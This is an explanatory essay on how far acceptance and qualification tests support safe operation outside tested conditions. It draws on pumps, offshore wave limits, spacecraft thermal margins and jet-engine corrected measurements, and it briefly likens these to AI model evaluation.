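# Does passing an acceptance test establish safe operation outside the tested environmental range?

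## What an acceptance test shows and what an operating envelope is

An acceptance test checks a delivered item against criteria that the buyer and supplier have agreed on, and the result decides whether the buyer takes the item. Shipyards, building contractors, engine makers and software firms all use such tests. Each test takes place under particular conditions, such as a certain temperature, load, fluid, road or set of inputs. Later use is often outside those conditions, and the question is how much a pass shows about safety there. Engineers have faced this question with spacecraft, jet engines, rocket boosters and aircraft. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it when they judge a model by its results on a set of test tasks and then release it to the public.

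Official definitions tie the acceptance test to a written requirement. The US Department of Energy's *Acceptance Testing* defines acceptance testing to include tests which demonstrate that installed equipment will work "satisfactorily and safely in accordance with plans and specifications". Equipment can therefore fully meet a specification that omits frost and still fail in frost. A result that the equipment must reach is called an acceptance criterion, and the department's *Acceptance Test Procedure and Plan* pairs the test methods for each component with its acceptance criteria. The software industry's standard glossary, as quoted in LIMSWiki's *Acceptance testing*, adds that the test enables the customer to decide whether to accept.

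### A pump accepted between 5 and 35 °C

Suppose a factory orders a water pump. The contract requires at least 20 litres a minute, no visible leak and a motor current below 4 amperes, at any temperature from 5 to 35 °C. An inspector runs the pump for an hour at each of 5, 20 and 35 °C. The pump meets every criterion and the factory pays. The following winter, maintenance staff move it to an unheated shed where the temperature falls to −15 °C.

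The tested range is the set of conditions that the tests covered. Here it includes a new pump, clean water and a steady electricity supply as well as temperature. Grit in the water would take the pump outside the tested range even on a mild day, but nobody reading the contract would notice, because it mentions only temperature.

Any conclusion about the pump at −15 °C is an extrapolation, meaning a conclusion about conditions outside the tested range. Trends within the range can support some extrapolations. If the motor current rises as the temperature falls from 35 to 5 °C because the grease thickens, the inspector can extend the curve and make a fair guess at the current at −15 °C. But water freezes at 0 °C and expands by about 9%, which can split the casing, and readings taken at 5 °C or above give no sign of this.

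The motor current is in the contract for an indirect reason. The factory wants bearings that last for years, and since nobody can observe years of wear in an hour, the inspector measures the current, which rises with friction. This is a proxy measurement: a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure the one that matters. The link between proxy and target has a range of its own. In the cold, thick grease raises the current even in a pump with sound bearings, so a limit of 4 amperes no longer separates good bearings from bad ones. (For some machines engineers have formulas that convert a reading to standard reference conditions.)

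An acceptance test also checks one delivered item, whereas a qualification test checks the design, usually under harsher conditions. These harsher tests can establish a margin, the difference between the conditions expected in use and those the design has been shown to withstand. The factory in the example has results for only one pump at three temperatures, so it has no such margin.

### Conditions tested, permitted and safe

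People use the word "envelope" for three different sets of conditions. The first is the tested range, which for the pump is 5 to 35 °C. The second is the operating envelope, the conditions in which somebody has declared the system fit to run. For the pump, this is the range the maker's label permits, which may be 0 to 40 °C. The third is the set of conditions in which the pump is actually safe. It might be safe a few degrees below freezing while the water keeps moving, but only down to freezing when the water stands still overnight. Nobody has written down this lower limit, and the label doesn't mention water flow, which the limit depends on.

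The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes actual limits in aviation from assumed ones. The "safety control envelope" is the actual boundary of what crews can safely recover from, whether or not anyone knows where it is. "Operational limits assumptions" are the boundaries that people imagine or write into procedures. For example, a procedure might allow an aircraft to taxi off the runway at up to 30 knots. On ice, the pilots may lose directional control at 20 knots. On a dry surface, with a rapid exit taxiway and steering by the rudder pedals, they may keep control at up to 45 knots. The written limit is then 10 knots too high on ice and 15 knots too low on the dry surface.

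Even within aviation, the term "flight envelope" is used inconsistently. Airbus's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) equates it with an aircraft's established operating limits, whereas the Foundation uses it to mean the region that is physically safe. The two may be close in a well-designed aircraft, which is probably why the ambiguity causes little trouble day to day. The difference matters a good deal, however, when assessing whether staying within the limits keeps people safe.

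A crew can break a limit and remain safe. In one of the Flight Safety Foundation's examples, an aircraft approaches a very long, dry runway well above the prescribed speed, with a strong headwind, and lands without danger. The Foundation thinks procedures should normally leave such a buffer between the rule and the hazard. But obeying every limit does not guarantee safety. The assumptions behind an aircraft's certified take-off performance may leave a buffer at one airport but fail at another when all the environmental circumstances there reach their limits together. Routine operation may never reveal this, because most runways in most weather satisfy the assumptions. A long record of uneventful flights is therefore weak evidence that take-off is safe under that combination of conditions.

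The Foundation's two concepts leave out the tested range, which must also be distinguished from them. Operators set their limits using regulations, manufacturers' guidance and their own experience as well as tests, so part of an operating envelope may rest on calculation or habit. For example, a buyer who sees "0 to 40 °C" on a pump's label cannot tell from it whether anyone ran the pump below 5 °C.

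### How operators write a wave limit

For offshore work, *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels* (Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas, 2026) defines operability envelopes as regions of wind, wave and current conditions within which a crew can carry out a given task safely and efficiently. "Operability envelope" means the same as operating envelope here. Dynamic positioning (DP) uses computer-controlled thrusters to hold a vessel in place without anchors.

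A vessel's operating limits are really limits on motion, such as how far a drilling rig drifts sideways, how hard the top of a crane accelerates, or how far a gangway between two vessels has to stretch. Weather forecasters instead predict significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves, and wave period, the time between crests. Engineers therefore translate motion limits into wave limits, using wave height as a proxy for motion. *Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices* (Kaasen and Ludvigsen, 2022) states that this translation assumes the state of the weather uniquely determines how the vessel responds.

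Forecasts are also wrong by some amount, so operators lower the limit before comparing it with a forecast. The formula in *DNV-ST-N001*, a standard from the classification society DNV (formerly Det Norske Veritas), is

OP_WF = α × OP_LIM

where OP_LIM is the limit for the operation, OP_WF is the highest forecast value at which the crew may start, and α, the "alpha factor", is a number below 1. Kaasen and Ludvigsen work through a case with a limit of 5.0 m and a factor of 0.8:

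0.8 × 5.0 m = 4.0 m

The crew stays in port when the forecast is 4.3 m, even though the limit is 5.0 m, because a factor of 0.8 lowers the highest acceptable forecast to 4.0 m. The 0.8 is only an example. *Improved Methodology of Weather Window Prediction for Offshore Operations* (Gintautas and Sørensen, 2017) explains that DNV tabulates the factor by the length of the operation, the type of weather limit and the quality of the forecast. Longer operations get a smaller factor because forecasts are less accurate further ahead.

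The one-metre margin between 4.0 and 5.0 metres covers only forecast error, not a faulty thruster or a vessel lying at a different angle to the waves than the analysts assumed. The correction also has a tested range. DNV introduced its factors for the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea, and a later thesis, *Alpha factors for the calculation of forecasted operational limits for marine operations*, considers such factors for the Barents Sea.

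Gutsch and colleagues' simulations of a gangway between a floating hotel for offshore workers and a production ship show how much the wave angle can matter. They ran many one-hour simulations of each sea state and calculated the share in which the gangway stayed within its limits. In 3.5 m waves with a period of 8 seconds, a 10 m/s wind and a weak current, 99% of the runs succeeded when the waves arrived 15 degrees off the production ship's bow, but only 2% did at 30 degrees. When the period was 13 seconds instead of 8, practically all the runs at 30 degrees succeeded. A rule that limits only wave height, such as "up to 3.5 m", would permit work in all three conditions.

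Gutsch and colleagues conclude from the same results that a single factor for forecast error is inadequate where the edge of the envelope is steep. At a wave period of 8 seconds, a rise in wave height from 3.0 to 3.5 m barely changes the success rate at 15 degrees off the bow, but cuts it from 53% to 2% at 30 degrees. A forecast that is half a metre too low therefore does little harm at 15 degrees but makes the operation almost certain to fail at 30 degrees.

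On a drilling rig, the share of thruster power in use climbs towards its maximum as the vessel nears its limit, so an officer watching it gets a warning. The gangway simulations showed no such climb. The share stayed at about half or less even in seas where nearly every run failed, because the gangway ran out of reach long before the thrusters ran out of power.

An operation can meet an acceptance criterion and still exceed its motion limit, even when the sea conditions match those assessed. Engineers often summarise a sea state by the "most probable maximum", the most likely value of the largest motion in a given period. Under the usual statistical model (a Gumbel distribution), the chance that the largest motion stays below this value is 1/e, or 37%. If an operator accepts a sea state because its most probable maximum just meets the limit, there is about a 63% chance that the largest motion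 in that period will exceed the limit.

Wave limits can also be too cautious. Gintautas and Sørensen used a range of possible forecasts to calculate the probability of failure from vessel and equipment motions. They found 57% more workable hours in their test period than the standard alpha-factor method gave. If their calculation is right, the standard method was keeping vessels idle in safe seas.

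### What 300 passes leave open

Even inside the tested range a pass has a statistical limit, and a short derivation gives its size. Let p be the unknown probability that the pump fails on any one start, and let the starts be independent of each other. The probability of n starts without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A large p makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

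(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 starts without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact value is 0.99%). A pump that fails once in 200 starts on average still has about a 22% chance of completing 300 starts without a failure, so an inspector cannot rule out that failure rate from such a record. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 starts takes about 30,000 starts without a failure. The rule also applies to simulations. Gutsch and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 runs for decisions based on a forecast, but 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and that bound assumes the simulation represents the sea accurately.

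Independence between trials is hard to achieve. If one pump is started 300 times in one afternoon, every start has the same seal, water and inspector, so the starts are closer to one trial of those things than to 300.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions sampled in the trials, so it carries over to use if that mix matches the one in use. Suppose that one start in ten in use happens at −15 °C, but all 300 test starts were between 5 and 35 °C. The clean record bounds the failure rate in mild weather at 1% but does not bound it in the cold. If every cold start fails, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%, about eleven times the figure the inspector would quote.

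Representative sampling solves this problem for the average rate, but it can miss rare conditions. If only one start in 1,000 happens in severe frost, 300 representative starts have a 74% chance of including none. The bound on the overall rate stays valid because so rare a condition adds little to the average, but it doesn't establish how reliably the pump will start in severe frost.

### Proof and justification

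If "establish" means "prove", passing an acceptance test does not establish safe operation outside the tested range. Two pumps could behave identically from 5 to 35 °C, yet one could survive at −15 °C while the other cracks. Their test records from the milder range would be the same, so the record could not show which pump had been tested. More tests in that range would not help. A million clean starts in mild weather would lower the upper bound on the failure rate there to three in a million, but would not reduce the uncertainty about operation in the cold.

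The question can also be whether a pass, together with other knowledge, can justify running the pump at −15 °C. Sometimes it can. Suppose the pump serves a closed circuit filled with an antifreeze mixture that stays liquid down to −30 °C. The seal maker's data show that the rubber remains flexible at −40 °C, and an engineer calculates from the grease maker's data that the motor can supply the extra starting current. This evidence addresses each familiar way in which cold stops a pump. The pass adds evidence that this particular pump has no gross defect and matches the design to which the data apply.

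The list may omit a condition that matters. By using antifreeze to deal with the cold, the owner has taken the pump outside the tested range of fluids. Antifreeze is thicker than water, especially in the cold, so the pump may no longer deliver its 20 litres a minute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the reasons written limits can differ from real ones include inaccurate assumptions and the omission of a significant parameter. Gutsch and colleagues report from experience that when predictions for offshore work fail, the cause is often a difference between the modelled vessel or sea and the real one, rather than a fault in the calculation method.

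So the strength of such an argument depends on how well people understand the mechanisms at work outside the tested range, and on how likely they are to have overlooked one. Both are matters of judgement, and the engineering and AI cases that follow show how such judgements have turned out.

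## Spacecraft thermal tests: how engineers build in a margin

The factory's pump had no margin because nobody had run that design in conditions harsher than the contract's. Spacecraft engineers do run such tests, because most satellites can't be repaired after launch. They heat and cool a specimen well past the temperatures they expect in orbit. If a unit in orbit runs hotter than they predicted, it may still be at a temperature where the design has already worked. This is the strongest engineering case for trusting hardware outside its expected conditions, but it depends mostly on testing a wider range and very little on inferring how the hardware will behave beyond that range.

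The US military's standard for these tests is SSC-S-016, which covers rockets and satellites. *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016* (Welch, 2026) explains where the standard's temperatures come from. It is a course from The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems. A revision due soon will relax some of the standard's requirements, such as the hours of testing. In the standard, a "unit" is a single piece of equipment, such as a battery or a radio transmitter.

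### Testing the design and testing each unit

For a qualification test, the manufacturer builds a specimen to the flight design. The specimen doesn't normally fly, because the harsh test conditions may use up much of its life. Every unit that will fly goes through a milder acceptance test, meant mainly to expose workmanship faults such as a poor solder joint. Engineers need both tests because a weak design and poor assembly can each occur without the other.

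Suppose a flight unit passes its acceptance test at +61 °C and engineers want to know whether it would work at +70 °C. Their evidence is that the qualification specimen worked at +71 °C, but this applies to the flight unit only if the two are alike. The acceptance test helps to show that they are, because a badly made unit would probably fail it.

Because specimens that never fly are expensive, some programmes instead test the first flight unit at levels between acceptance and qualification and then fly it, a strategy called protoqualification. Welch (2010), in *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines*, rates its risk as medium, compared with minimal for full qualification. Protoqualification demonstrates less margin and causes wear on the unit that will go into orbit.

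Each of these tests cycles the unit repeatedly between cold and hot. For electronic units, SSC-S-016 requires 14 cycles for acceptance, 20 for protoqualification and 27 for qualification. In two data sets covering about 2,500 units, half of the failures appeared in the first cycle and about 95% had appeared by the fourteenth. Some suppliers propose stopping at eight cycles. Welch estimates that this would let another two to four hidden defects through to the assembled satellite, and that one to three of them would probably still be there at launch.

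Some defects get through even the full programme. Between 2001 and 2017, engineers put 40 assembled military satellites through a final thermal test in a vacuum chamber. They found 130 failures serious enough to harm the mission or its reliability, about three per satellite. In 42% of these cases, an earlier test had imposed the same environment and should have caught the fault. Passing an acceptance test is therefore imperfect evidence that a unit will work, even at the temperatures where it passed.

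### From a predicted temperature to a test temperature

Engineers begin with a computer model of the heat that a unit receives from the Sun, the Earth and its own electronics, and of the heat it loses to space. They run the model for the worst combinations of these and obtain a hottest and a coldest temperature. They then widen the range by 11 °C at each end to allow for errors in the model, which gives the acceptance range. Protoqualification adds a further 5 °C at each end and qualification adds 10 °C:

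acceptance range = (coldest prediction − 11 °C) to (hottest prediction + 11 °C)

qualification range = (coldest prediction − 21 °C) to (hottest prediction + 21 °C)

The standard also sets default minimum ranges for electronic units. Welch (2021) states in *Thermal Test Tailoring Guidelines for Class C and D Space Programs* that the test must cover both ranges, so the more severe limit applies at each end.

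Take a unit that the model predicts will run between −5 and +52 °C:

| Test | Prediction with margins | Default minimum | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −16 to +63 °C | −24 to +61 °C | −24 to +63 °C |
| Protoqualification | −21 to +68 °C | −29 to +66 °C | −29 to +68 °C |
| Qualification | −26 to +73 °C | −34 to +71 °C | −34 to +73 °C |

The hot limit comes from the prediction and the cold limit from the default. By the end of qualification, the design has worked at 21 °C above the hottest temperature predicted for it and 29 °C below the coldest predicted.

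The default test temperatures exist because the tests are meant to expose flaws as well as imitate flight. Large temperature swings strain joints and wires, so hidden flaws cause failures while engineers can still repair them. If heaters kept a unit between 15 and 25 °C in orbit, a test based only on the predicted temperatures would strain it very little.

Designers set the default cold test temperature by working down from the hot one, not by predicting how cold the unit will get in space. The heat that semiconductors can tolerate limits the plate under the unit to roughly 70 °C. Designers then subtract the temperature range they want the test to cover. For qualification that range is 105 °C, so the default cold temperature is 71 − 105 = −34 °C. Many units will never come near that temperature in use.

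### What the margins cover

The 11 °C figure comes from comparing satellites' temperatures in orbit with their models' predictions. Over three decades, the error has stayed within 11 °C about 95% of the time, or two standard deviations. On a satellite with 100 units, about five can be expected to differ from prediction by more than that. If the error is in the harmful direction and the default range is no wider, such a unit runs outside its acceptance range and depends on the margin demonstrated on the qualification specimen.

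This is good evidence compared with what supports most engineering margins. European and Japanese data agree with it, and the figure still holds even though satellites now produce much more heat per square metre. But the comparisons use predictions for the beginning of a satellite's life, so they are weaker evidence about its later years, after sunlight and radiation have aged the surfaces that control its temperature.

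Welch attributes the extra 10 °C for qualification, by contrast, to a "general agreement by contractors" on how much further they could stress hardware without damaging it or noticeably shortening its life. This margin is not a physical constant, and other organisations use different ones. NASA's *System Thermal Testing* (2003), for example, sets the qualification range at 20 °C above and 15 °C below the temperatures allowed in flight. The two standards may define their starting ranges differently, so the totals are not directly comparable.

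In Welch's 2010 guidelines, the qualification margin has to allow for flight units that are slightly less rugged than the qualification specimen, wear from repeated acceptance tests, and extreme conditions in flight. If operators treated the margin as spare operating range and routinely ran a unit at the qualification limit, no margin would remain to protect a unit of below-average quality.

The guidelines therefore call for requalification when a new prediction leaves less than half of the original margin. Suppose analysts raise the hottest prediction for the example unit from 52 to 58 °C. Adding 11 °C gives 69 °C, which is 4 °C below the 73 °C at which the specimen worked. That is less than half of the original 10 °C margin, so the old qualification no longer suffices, even though 58 °C is well inside the tested range.

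Cheaper missions often go without this protection. A military handbook that Welch summarises in the 2021 report sorts missions into classes A to D by importance and tolerance of risk. Class C hardware receives only acceptance tests, which include the 11 °C for model error but no further design margin. Thermal tests are optional for class D units. Two satellites can therefore both carry "tested" electronics even though engineers have run only one of the designs hotter than its acceptance limit.

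These margins all apply to temperature and give no protection against a condition that is missing from the test. Many thermal tests take place in air or nitrogen, because circulating gas changes a unit's temperature quickly. Such a test can expose a cracked joint, but it cannot detect the electrical arcing that occurs in some equipment in a vacuum. SSC-S-016 lets manufacturers skip the vacuum test for acceptance units only after tests on a qualification or protoqualification unit of the same design have shown that a vacuum makes no difference.

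### Survival limits

A unit must meet its specification everywhere between its operating limits. Its survival limits are wider. At a survival temperature, the unit must switch on but may perform badly, as long as it shows no loss of performance after returning to the operating range. A radio might transmit too weakly at −40 °C and still pass if it regained full power on warming to −24 °C.

Satellites usually reach such temperatures when something else has gone wrong, such as a heater failing or the spacecraft losing control of its orientation and turning its electronics away from the Sun. Ground controllers can't fix anything until the radio and the computer start in the cold. The standard therefore requires a survival demonstration for acceptance units, and Welch calls it crucial for any unit involved in recovering from a fault.

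So a record that a unit "passed at −40 °C" can mean either that the unit worked properly at that temperature or only that it started and later recovered.

### Predicting fatigue from its mechanism

A satellite in low orbit passes in and out of the Earth's shadow about 15 times a day. No acceptance test can reproduce years of this heating and cooling, so engineers extrapolate using a model of how it causes damage.

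When a circuit board warms up, the board and the parts on it expand by different amounts, and the solder between them deforms slightly. Repeated deformation eventually cracks the joint, much as repeated bending breaks a paper clip. The Coffin-Manson relation describes this kind of fatigue: the number of cycles that a joint survives falls as a power of the deformation in each cycle. If the deformation is proportional to the temperature swing ΔT, two tests do equal damage when they have the same value of

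N × ΔTⁿ

where N is the number of cycles. SSC-S-016 uses an exponent n of 1.4. Suppose a delicate instrument can tolerate a swing of only 60 °C instead of the usual 85 °C. To match 14 standard cycles it needs

14 × (85/60)^1.4 ≈ 23 cycles

By the same formula, the qualification test's 27 cycles over 105 °C do as much damage as about 36 cycles over 85 °C, or roughly two and a half acceptance tests. A flight unit that fails its acceptance test and is repaired may need to be tested again, and the qualification result supports doing so.

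Extrapolating from the test chamber to years in orbit is much less secure. Suppose a unit's temperature swings by 10 °C on every orbit. With an exponent of 1.4, the 27 qualification cycles are equivalent to

27 × (105/10)^1.4 ≈ 730 orbits

or about seven weeks. The exponent depends on the material, however, and if it were 2.5 for the weakest joint, the same test would represent about 9,600 orbits, or 21 months. For the delicate instrument, the same change of exponent would raise the requirement from 23 cycles to 33, an increase of less than half. Over this longer reach it changes the answer thirteenfold. The course warns that a unit may need additional cycles to demonstrate its life in orbit.

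The relation also applies to only one mechanism. Some defects grow by diffusion, the slow movement of atoms through a hot material, and their growth depends more on the time spent hot than on the number of cycles. SSC-S-016 therefore also requires 200 hours of thermal testing, which the coming revision will cut to 150 or 175.

Cold can cause a more abrupt change. Adhesives and coatings are polymers, and each has a glass transition, a temperature region in which it changes from soft and rubbery to hard and glassy as it cools. Welch lists this among the causes of cold failure in electronics. Suppose the adhesive under a ceramic part hardens at about −45 °C. In every test down to −34 °C, the adhesive is soft and absorbs the mismatch between the part and the board. At −60 °C, the hardened adhesive might transmit enough force to crack the part on the first cooling. The Coffin-Manson formula would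 predict only about 36% more damage per cycle, based on the temperature swing widening from 105 to 131 °C.

This is the same problem as the water freezing in the pump. Here, though, the engineer can address it by having a laboratory measure the glass transition on a small sample of the adhesive, provided someone thinks to ask for the measurement.

Sometimes a test reveals a failure mechanism and nobody investigates it. The 2010 guidelines describe a laser for a military space programme in which solder contaminated the fine gold wires that carried current to the diodes. The wires broke several times during qualification. The vendor replaced them without analysing the cause and asserted that the failures would not recur. After a month in flight, the corroded wires cracked from thermal fatigue.

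### Qualification by similarity

Engineers often want to reuse equipment that has worked before, with small changes. Qualification by similarity lets them apply an earlier unit's test results to the new one without repeating every test. This extrapolates from one design to another, and Welch's conditions for it are strict.

The earlier unit must have passed qualification tests itself, rather than being qualified by similarity, because a series of small changes could otherwise produce a unit very different from any that engineers had tested. Its test environments must have been at least as severe and long-lasting as those planned for the new unit's qualification. The new design must be a minor variation that performs a similar function, and adding or removing moving parts, glass, ceramics or crystals is usually too large a change. The same manufacturer must have built both units in the same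 facility with the same tools and processes. Moving production to another building requires requalification, even if nothing else has deliberately changed.

The last condition, keeping the factory unchanged, helps hold constant the unlisted conditions that can affect a specimen's test result. The test plan includes temperature, load and vibration, but probably not the habits of an experienced technician or the humidity of a workshop, which also affect the product.

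Applying the conditions still takes judgement, because a unit rarely qualifies entirely by similarity. Suppliers discontinue parts and missions differ, so specialists decide which differences need a new test. The guidelines recommend that a board independent of the producer review their decision.

A replacement resin for a rocket nozzle shows how such a judgement can fail. The resin met the written specification, other programmes had used it, and it had passed a range of laboratory tests. But engineers had measured its properties at room temperature, although the nozzle would approach 1,600 °C in flight, and had tested its thermal expansion by heating it slowly, which gave gas time to escape. In a test firing the resin gave off gas, its layers separated and the flame burned through. By then crews were already preparing two rockets with the same material for launch.

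Laboratory testing at a higher maximum temperature might not have revealed the fault, because the fault also depended on the speed of heating. The test firing revealed it because it reproduced the conditions of use together, including one whose importance the engineers had missed.

A good record can also justify less testing of later units. *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles* (Welch and McCarthy, 2020) allows acceptance tests to drop from 14 cycles to 10 for electronics with proven reliability. The conditions resemble those for similarity, and the failure rate must not be rising. The paper allows no reduction for qualification tests. A unit needs requalification only when its design, environment or manufacturing process has changed significantly, and such a change means the old record no longer describes the new unit.

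### Use beyond the qualified range

Manufacturers that test their products harshly still warn customers to stay within the stated limits. In a datasheet footnote, Texas Instruments describes qualifying a component for reliable operation over an extended temperature range, with tests that include humidity and temperature cycling. The company warns against treating those tests as "justifying use of this component beyond specified performance and environmental limits".

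The warning is consistent with the evidence. A stress test can show that samples survive harsh treatment, but a customer needs every delivered part to work correctly. For example, a voltage regulator might survive weeks in an oven but supply the wrong voltage while hot.

SEBoK's *Qualification (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, states, "Never operate outside the qualified range." It draws this lesson from the Challenger accident, in which NASA launched a space shuttle in weather colder than the stated range for its booster seals.

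Obeying the rule can also have serious drawbacks. On one NASA mission, engineers decided, after weighing the costs, not to power the radio amplifiers during a shock test. They had no evidence that the amplifiers could withstand a shock while running, so the flight team had to keep them off during certain events, including the pressurisation of the propellant tanks. The team never heard from the spacecraft again and lost the mission. Welch recounts that, because the amplifiers had been off, the team also had no data from the critical minutes to help explain the loss.

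## Jet engines: corrected measurements and the limits of stable running

A jet engine takes in tens of kilograms of air a second, and most test stands draw that air from outdoors, so engineers can't choose its temperature as they can in a spacecraft test chamber. The same engine therefore gives different readings in January and July, and less thrust on a plateau than at the coast. To compare a reading with the contract, the buyer has to know how the engine would have performed on a standard day. Engineers calculate this with formulas that they also use to predict how an engine tested in one climate will run in another. Those predictions are extrapolations, but they have a stronger basis in physics than most.

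### Converting a reading to standard conditions

A standard day has an air temperature of 15 °C, or 288.15 K on the scale that starts at absolute zero, and a pressure of 101.325 kPa. Engineers express the temperature T and pressure p of the air entering the engine as fractions of these values:

θ = T / 288.15 K

δ = p / 101.325 kPa

They then correct the rotation speed N, the airflow W (the mass of air entering each second) and the thrust F:

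corrected speed = N / √θ

corrected airflow = W√θ / δ

corrected thrust = F / δ

Suppose a contract requires 65 kN of thrust at a particular corrected speed. The test stand is on high ground, where the pressure is 95 kPa, and the engine produces 62 kN. Here δ is 95/101.325, or about 0.938, so the corrected thrust is 62/0.938 ≈ 66.1 kN. The engine passes, although its measured thrust is 3 kN below the required figure.

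The speed correction depends only on temperature:

| Air temperature | √θ | Corrected speed at 10,000 rpm | Actual speed needed for 10,000 corrected rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 0.937 | about 10,670 rpm | about 9,370 rpm |
| 15 °C | 1.000 | 10,000 rpm | 10,000 rpm |
| 40 °C | 1.042 | about 9,590 rpm | about 10,420 rpm |

An engine that has run at up to 10,000 rpm on a 15 °C day is therefore outside its tested range at 10,000 rpm on a −20 °C day. The rev counter shows the same speed, but the corrected speed, which is the relevant one for the airflow, is nearly 7% above the tested maximum.

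### Why the correction works

The formulas depend on the Mach number, which is the speed of a flow divided by the speed of sound in it. When air passes through two engines of the same shape at the same Mach numbers, it flows in nearly the same pattern, with shock waves and pressure changes in the same places.

The speed of sound is proportional to √T, so a blade's Mach number is proportional to N/√T and stays constant when N/√θ does. The airflow, W, is density times speed times area. Density is proportional to p/T and, at a fixed Mach number, speed is proportional to √T. W is therefore proportional to p/√T, and W√θ/δ stays constant. Thrust, F, is roughly the airflow times the speed the engine adds to it. That added speed is also proportional to √T, so thrust is proportional to p and F/δ stays constant.

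*Performance Parameters for Jet-Propulsion Engines* (Sanders, 1946), a report from the US government's engine laboratory in Cleveland, gives a fuller derivation. For two flows to be similar, the passages must have the same shape and the gases must be equally compressible. The flows must also have the same Mach number and the same Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity (its resistance to shearing). Combustion must raise the temperature in the same proportion and in the same places.

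The laboratory checked the theory on a turbojet at simulated altitudes of 10,000 to 30,000 feet. At a given flight Mach number, the corrected thrust readings from all the altitudes fell close to a single curve, with slight deviations at high engine speeds. The corrected fuel readings, however, gave a separate curve for each altitude until Sanders allowed for combustion efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that the burner actually releases. Fuel evaporates and burns at rates that depend on the actual temperature and pressure, which can differ even when the Mach number is the same.

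Thrust also needed a different curve for each flight Mach number, so a stationary test can't by itself give the thrust at 800 km/h, however carefully its results are corrected.

### What breaks it

In thin air at high altitude, the Reynolds number falls and viscosity slows more of the air next to the blades. According to the textbook *Aircraft Engines and Gas Turbines*, a compressor stage's performance can be correlated by Mach number alone only above a Reynolds number of about 300,000, based on the width of the blade from front to back. A blade 3 cm wide in a 300 m/s flow has a Reynolds number of roughly 600,000 at sea level, but about 250,000 at the same blade Mach number on an airliner cruising at 11,000 m. Sanders found no noticeable Reynolds number effect up to 30,000 feet (about 9,100 m), but that result applies to one engine and its blades.

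Humidity raises the speed of sound because water vapour is lighter than dry air. In saturated air at 40 °C, sound travels about 1% faster than in dry air at the same temperature, and a correction for temperature alone does not account for this. The corrections also require, more basically, that the engine have the same shape as the one on the test stand. Ice on the inlet or sand wear on the blades changes that shape, and adjusting for temperature and pressure cannot correct for the change.

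The formulas also don't account for the strength of the engine's parts. At 40 °C, the engine in the table must turn at about 10,420 rpm to have the same internal airflow that it has at 9,370 rpm at −20 °C. The outward force on the blades grows with the square of the actual speed, so it is about 24% higher on the hot day. The temperatures inside the engine rise in the same proportion. If the gas entering the turbine is at 1,300 K on the cold day, similar flow on the hot day requires about 1,610 K, which could ruin the blades. A cold-weather test can therefore be poor evidence about whether the engine will survive a hot day, even if it is good evidence about the airflow.

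### The compressor map

Before fuel burns in a jet engine, a compressor raises the pressure of the air, often more than twentyfold. Its blades push the air from low pressure to high. If the pressure behind them rises too far for the amount of air flowing through, the flow separates from the blades and the compressor abruptly loses its ability to pump.

In a surge, the pressure collapses and recovers 5 to 20 times a second in medium and large engines, and the air may flow backwards for part of each cycle. According to *Aircraft Propulsion Systems Technology and Design* (Oates, 1989), this can bend flexible blades so far that they hit each other. An instability that lasts longer than about a tenth of a second can also overheat the turbine or put out the flame.

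Engineers plot the safe region on a compressor map. The horizontal axis is corrected airflow, and the vertical axis is the pressure ratio, which is the compressor's outlet pressure divided by its inlet pressure. Each curve across the map represents one corrected speed. Because the map uses corrected values, the same map can be used in winter and summer, as long as the conditions for similar flow hold.

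The upper boundary is the surge line. To find it, testers hold the corrected speed constant and slowly restrict the outlet until the compressor becomes unstable. Oates prefers the name "aerodynamic stability limit line", because a different instability, rotating stall, sometimes comes first. In rotating stall, a patch of blocked flow travels round the compressor at about half the speed of the rotor. At some low speeds, turbulence increases without a sharp onset of instability, so someone has to judge where the usable range ends.

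Below it runs the operating line, which joins the points where the engine runs steadily because the turbine supplies exactly the power that the compressor takes. Surge margin is the gap between the two lines at the same corrected airflow, as a fraction of the operating pressure ratio:

surge margin = (PR_surge − PR_operating) / PR_operating

If an engine runs at a pressure ratio of 20 and would surge at 25, its margin is (25 − 20)/20, or 25%.

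An engine's operability envelope is the set of altitudes, flight speeds, manoeuvres and throttle movements for which enough of this margin remains. Altitude and speed alone don't determine whether an engine is safe, just as wave height alone didn't for the offshore vessels. An engine can run smoothly at a given altitude and speed with the throttle steady, but surge there when the pilot moves the throttle.

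### What uses up the margin

Rapid throttle movements reduce the margin considerably. The engine accelerates only when the turbine produces more power than the compressor takes, so the control system adds fuel. Burning that fuel raises the pressure behind the compressor and pushes the operating point towards the surge line. A quicker response uses more of the margin, so designers limit the fuel. Sudden changes of power also make the casing and rotor expand at different rates, which can widen the gaps at the blade tips.

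Uneven air at the inlet further reduces the stability margin. When an aircraft flies at a steep angle or slips sideways, some of the blades may pass through a region of low pressure on every turn and meet the air at a bad angle. That angle causes the loss of margin, but it is hard to measure inside an engine. Engineers use the pattern of pressures at the inlet as a proxy because they found that it predicts the loss well enough.

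The proxy is incomplete. SAE International's *Gas Turbine Engine Inlet Flow Distortion Guidelines* (2017) covers uneven pressure but not how other kinds of uneven flow, such as a stream of hot air, affect stability. Distortion also doesn't always reduce stall margin, as it usually does. Toracchio (2025) tested a compressor stage with uneven inlet pressure and found that its stall margin rose while its performance fell. The designer of a new engine can't assume that any departure from the usual relation will also be in the safe direction.

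An engine gradually loses surge margin as sand erodes the blades, dirt builds up on them and their tips wear, all of which lower the surge line. New engines also differ slightly from each other, and fuel controls are not perfectly repeatable.

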